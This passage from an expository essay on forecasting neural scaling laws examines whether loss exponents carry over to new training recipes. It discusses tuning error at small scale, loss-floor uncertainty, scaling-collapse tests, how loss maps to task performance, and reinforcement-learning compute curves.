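3. The new recipe meets the conditions under which the property governs the exponent.
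4. The exponent is what a forecast needs.

### Whether the data fix the exponent

Liu and Gore reject the first premise because they trace the exponents to mechanisms that current language models share. They point out that in many data-driven models the exponent also depends on the architecture, for example on the number of linear layers. The random-walk experiments in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also count against the premise, since the loss followed a power law even though the correlations in the data did not.

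Even a forecaster who only needs the exponent to survive a change of recipe has reason to care what causes it, because the two explanations imply different risks. If the data fix the exponent, the risky recipes are those that let a model use structure it could not use before. If generic mechanisms fix it, the risk comes from replacing softmax or changing how work is divided among layers. A forecaster who cannot tell which explanation is right has to watch for both kinds of change.

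### Whether the property exists apart from a learner

The dimension of text depends on the network used to measure it, and kernel spectra depend on the kernel. Even the power law can come partly from the learner. *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* compares the eigenvalues of real datasets with those that exact power-law data would produce. Raw CIFAR-10 photographs matched poorly. After a random mapping to 10,000 features and a ReLU, a power law with a slope of about 1.2 fitted well, apart from small regular deviations. Handwritten digits fitted poorly even after this step. Wikipedia tokens, treated in a similar way, gave a slope of about 1. If the loss exponent is the slope minus 1, the exponent for these tokens would be near zero, much as Hutter found for single words.

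The best reply is to weaken the premise. A forecaster needs only a property that many learners share, not one that exists without any learner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of such a property in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimizers, then compared their losses on thousands of batches of unseen text. After 10,000 training steps, the smallest models trained with Muon and Adam differed in loss by about 0.07 nats on nearly every batch. Other optimizers, several kinds of attention and different activation functions also shifted the loss by nearly the same amount across batches. The shifts were not uniform when models were trained on scientific papers or code instead of web text, even with the same optimizer.

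The networks' internal representations grew less alike during training, so the pattern cannot be explained by every optimizer finding the same features. The training data seem to determine which texts are relatively hard to predict for a broad range of learners, but the pattern failed between a model of width 768 and one of width 64. Each batch also averages over many tokens, which could hide a recipe's improvement on rare skills alone. The result is evidence for a shared property of the data, but it does not give an exponent, because a uniform gap at one scale does not show how the gap will change at the next.

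### Telling from small runs whether a recipe belongs to the class

Once the property is relative to a class of learners, the forecast depends on whether the new recipe belongs to that class. Training small models with the new recipe and checking whether they have the old exponent is one test, but it can miss a small change in the exponent, because such a change has little effect at small scale.

Suppose the exponent is 0.30 under the old recipe and 0.33 under the new one, and the two recipes perform equally at some small scale. After a tenfold increase in scale, the new recipe's reducible loss is lower by about 7 percent. If the old recipe has 0.3 nats of reducible loss at that point, the difference is 0.02 nats. After a ten-thousandfold increase, the new recipe's reducible loss is 24 percent lower.

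Researchers can measure a difference of 0.02 nats. *Nexus* (2026), which tests a change of optimizer, treats gaps above 0.01 as non-trivial. Attributing the difference to the exponent is harder, because imperfect tuning can have a much larger effect.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning small models need. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 hyperparameter settings per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

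At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is almost 0.3 nats per token, more than ten times the difference the forecaster is looking for. A new recipe that is hard to tune will therefore tend to show too steep a slope, as Porian and colleagues' untuned runs did.

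This search takes little compute. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues estimate that after trying M random settings, the remaining tuning error shrinks as M^(−2/h), where h is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the error takes 1.4 times as many runs if h is 1, but 4 times as many if h is 4. In their experiments h fell towards 1 as models grew, so most of the search should be done at the smallest sizes.

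Tuning does not remove the uncertainty about the floor, or irreducible loss. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. At large enough scales, the difference between two extrapolated curves is just the difference between their floors.

They ran into this problem when they compared transformers with normalization layers before each sublayer (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. Post-norm appeared to overtake it at larger scales when the fit gave each design its own floor, but not when the two shared one. Both versions of the fit predicted the losses of held-out 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so they could not tell from the data which design would be better at larger scales.

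Assuming the same loss floor for two recipes is safe only when both can use the same information, and this is least likely for the recipes whose exponents are most in doubt.

### Rescaled loss curves as a test

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, proposed a test that uses the entire loss curve, which contains more information than the final loss. They trained each model for the number of steps that makes best use of compute at its size. They then divided its reducible loss at every point by its final reducible loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for different sizes coincided, which they call collapse. Their examples included transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters that predicted chess moves or image data.

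At a constant learning rate, collapse follows from the Chinchilla formula:

1. At the best split of compute, the data term equals r times the parameter term, where r = α/β.
2. After a fraction x of training, the parameter term is the same as at the end, but the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β).
3. The rescaled loss is therefore (r × x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1).

The result doesn't depend on model size or the coefficients. If α and β are both one third, a model of any size has 1.5 times its final reducible loss when it is one eighth of the way through training.

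The test is sensitive because random variation partly cancels when each curve is divided by its own endpoint. In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves for different model sizes were closer together late in training than repeated runs of a single model. Qiu and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task, using the same learning rate at every width instead of a rule that adjusts it to width. The curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were still almost identical. A forecaster could therefore detect a badly scaled recipe before the problem shows up in the final losses.

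Collapse shows that a new recipe follows a consistent power law, so its own small runs are worth extrapolating. It does not show that the new recipe has the old exponent, because two recipes with different exponents can each collapse onto their own curve.

Comparing the two curves could in principle reveal a change of exponent, since the formula depends only on α and β, but the difference is small. One eighth of the way through training, the rescaled loss is 1.43 if both exponents are 0.30 and 1.49 if both are 0.33. If the reducible loss at the end is 0.3 nats, an error of about 0.04 nats in the estimated floor would hide this difference.

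*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed only when all sizes had the same tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule, and AdamW averaging timescale, which is roughly the share of the run over which past updates still affect the weights. The curves for Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter, did not collapse. In one run with 1.8 billion parameters, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve turned upward.

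These conditions make optimizers harder to compare, because a new optimizer may have no equivalent of AdamW's timescale, and its curve could then change shape even if the exponent stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting an estimated irreducible loss, while Bergsma and colleagues got theirs without subtracting anything. Collapse is therefore more useful for finding faults in a recipe than for measuring its exponents.

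The uniform shifts that Zhang and colleagues found suggest a complementary test. If a new recipe lowered the loss much more on some kinds of text, such as long documents, than on others, it would probably be using structure that the old recipe did not use. That would be a reason to distrust the old exponent even if the average losses still fitted it.

### What a forecast needs besides the exponent

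A forecast can be far off even if its exponent is correct. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, as Liu and Gore propose. A forecaster who overestimates the coefficient by 10 percent will overestimate the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.1^6, or about 1.8. An error in the floor can matter more. If the target seems to be 0.2 nats above the floor but is actually 0.15 above it, reaching it takes 5.6 times as much compute as predicted.

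For short-range forecasts, the coefficient can matter more than a small change in the exponent. A constant 1.4-fold gain, like the one measured for Muon, saves more compute than a 5 percent increase in the compute exponent until the old recipe's compute has grown about a thousandfold. Liu and Gore therefore want researchers to measure how the coefficients respond to data, architecture and optimizer. Researchers can estimate a new recipe's coefficients from a few well-tuned runs, but no theory yet predicts them.

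### From loss to capability

Most people who use forecasts want to know what a model will be able to do, so they also need to know how loss relates to task performance. Several studies have found that this relation holds when the recipe changes but the training data stay the same. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study of more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), the loss-to-loss curves, which included losses on practical tasks, moved with the training data but hardly with the architecture. Lourie and colleagues likewise found that their pre-norm and post-norm models had similar task accuracy at equal loss.

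*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a single curve that held across model sizes and several strategies for expanding a limited dataset. On tasks where small models score near chance, it measured loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy.

That substitution makes the trend smoother but measures something different. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' study, a Mamba model's loss on the correct answers to science questions followed the predicted curve, although the model never did better than chance at choosing those answers. A forecast of task loss can therefore be accurate without showing when a model will become useful.

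Forecasts of accuracy on individual tasks are less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The 39 percent figure is uncertain because the cases were classified by eye, and *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* found that this classification had a reliability of only 0.09 against a strict formal criterion. Averages over many tasks are steadier, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes, and so are measures based on loss.

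Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest exception to a shared curve. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained such models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts, the subnetworks the model chooses from for each token. More experts lowered the training loss and improved performance on factual questions. On mathematical word problems, performance improved up to a point and then got worse, even as the training loss kept falling. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more computation per token were better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed the difference.

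Smaller discrepancies appear in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a wide network of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had clearly lower training loss but slightly worse task results.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay. In three of five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse after further training on specific tasks.
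- *Nexus* changed how the optimizer works and improved task performance while leaving the pretraining loss almost the same.
- *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a gap of 0.017 nats between Muon and AdamW on a 130-million-parameter model. Average accuracy on seven tasks differed by only 0.3 points, with no consistent winner.

The last result is weak evidence against a link, because models of that size score near chance on several of the tasks. Still, these cases together limit what a forecaster can infer from a small improvement in loss. Large differences in loss still predict average performance well when the data are the same. For reasoning tasks, or for a recipe that changes how much computation each token receives, a forecaster needs to check the old relation between loss and performance on models trained with the new recipe. This check takes little compute compared with pretraining, but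 the models must be large enough to score above chance.

### Reinforcement learning

The premises fit reinforcement learning worst. In this stage of training, a language model writes answers to a set of problems, a checker rewards the correct ones, and the optimizer makes rewarded answers more likely. Even if the problems are fixed, the model learns from text it generates. A better learner therefore produces different training data, so there is no fixed body of text whose statistics could set the exponent.

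Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this stage in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of unseen problems that the model solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

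Here R0 is the starting score, C is compute, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Well past Cmid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks approximately as C^(−B), so B acts as a scaling exponent.

In these experiments B was around 2. At that value, a model has made 80 percent of its possible gain at twice the midpoint compute and 99 percent at ten times the midpoint. Beyond that, performance depends almost entirely on the ceiling, which, unlike the irreducible loss in pretraining, varies with the recipe.

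| Change to the recipe | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO (formulas that turn rewards into updates) | Much higher ceiling |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower early progress |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower early progress |
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
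| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| A different way of normalizing rewards | Little difference |

Small experiments can mislead when changes slow early progress, because the recipe that leads at first can lose later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers these results, ranks model size as the most influential of the choices. The larger model, a mixture of experts, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

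A choice that raises the ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one option at a time. Most variants reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Restoring DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. Higher precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model within ScaleRL, although it still helped the larger one. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so the gain of 0.09 from higher precision in the earlier recipe is well beyond chance, but many smaller differences could be due to chance.

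Forecasts within a single stable recipe worked well. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours predicted performance at 16,000, and a curve fitted up to 50,000 predicted performance at 100,000. These are only twofold extrapolations, far shorter than forecasters attempt in pretraining, and each needed a long run with the same recipe. The forecasts were also for performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while scores on these new problems were still rising.
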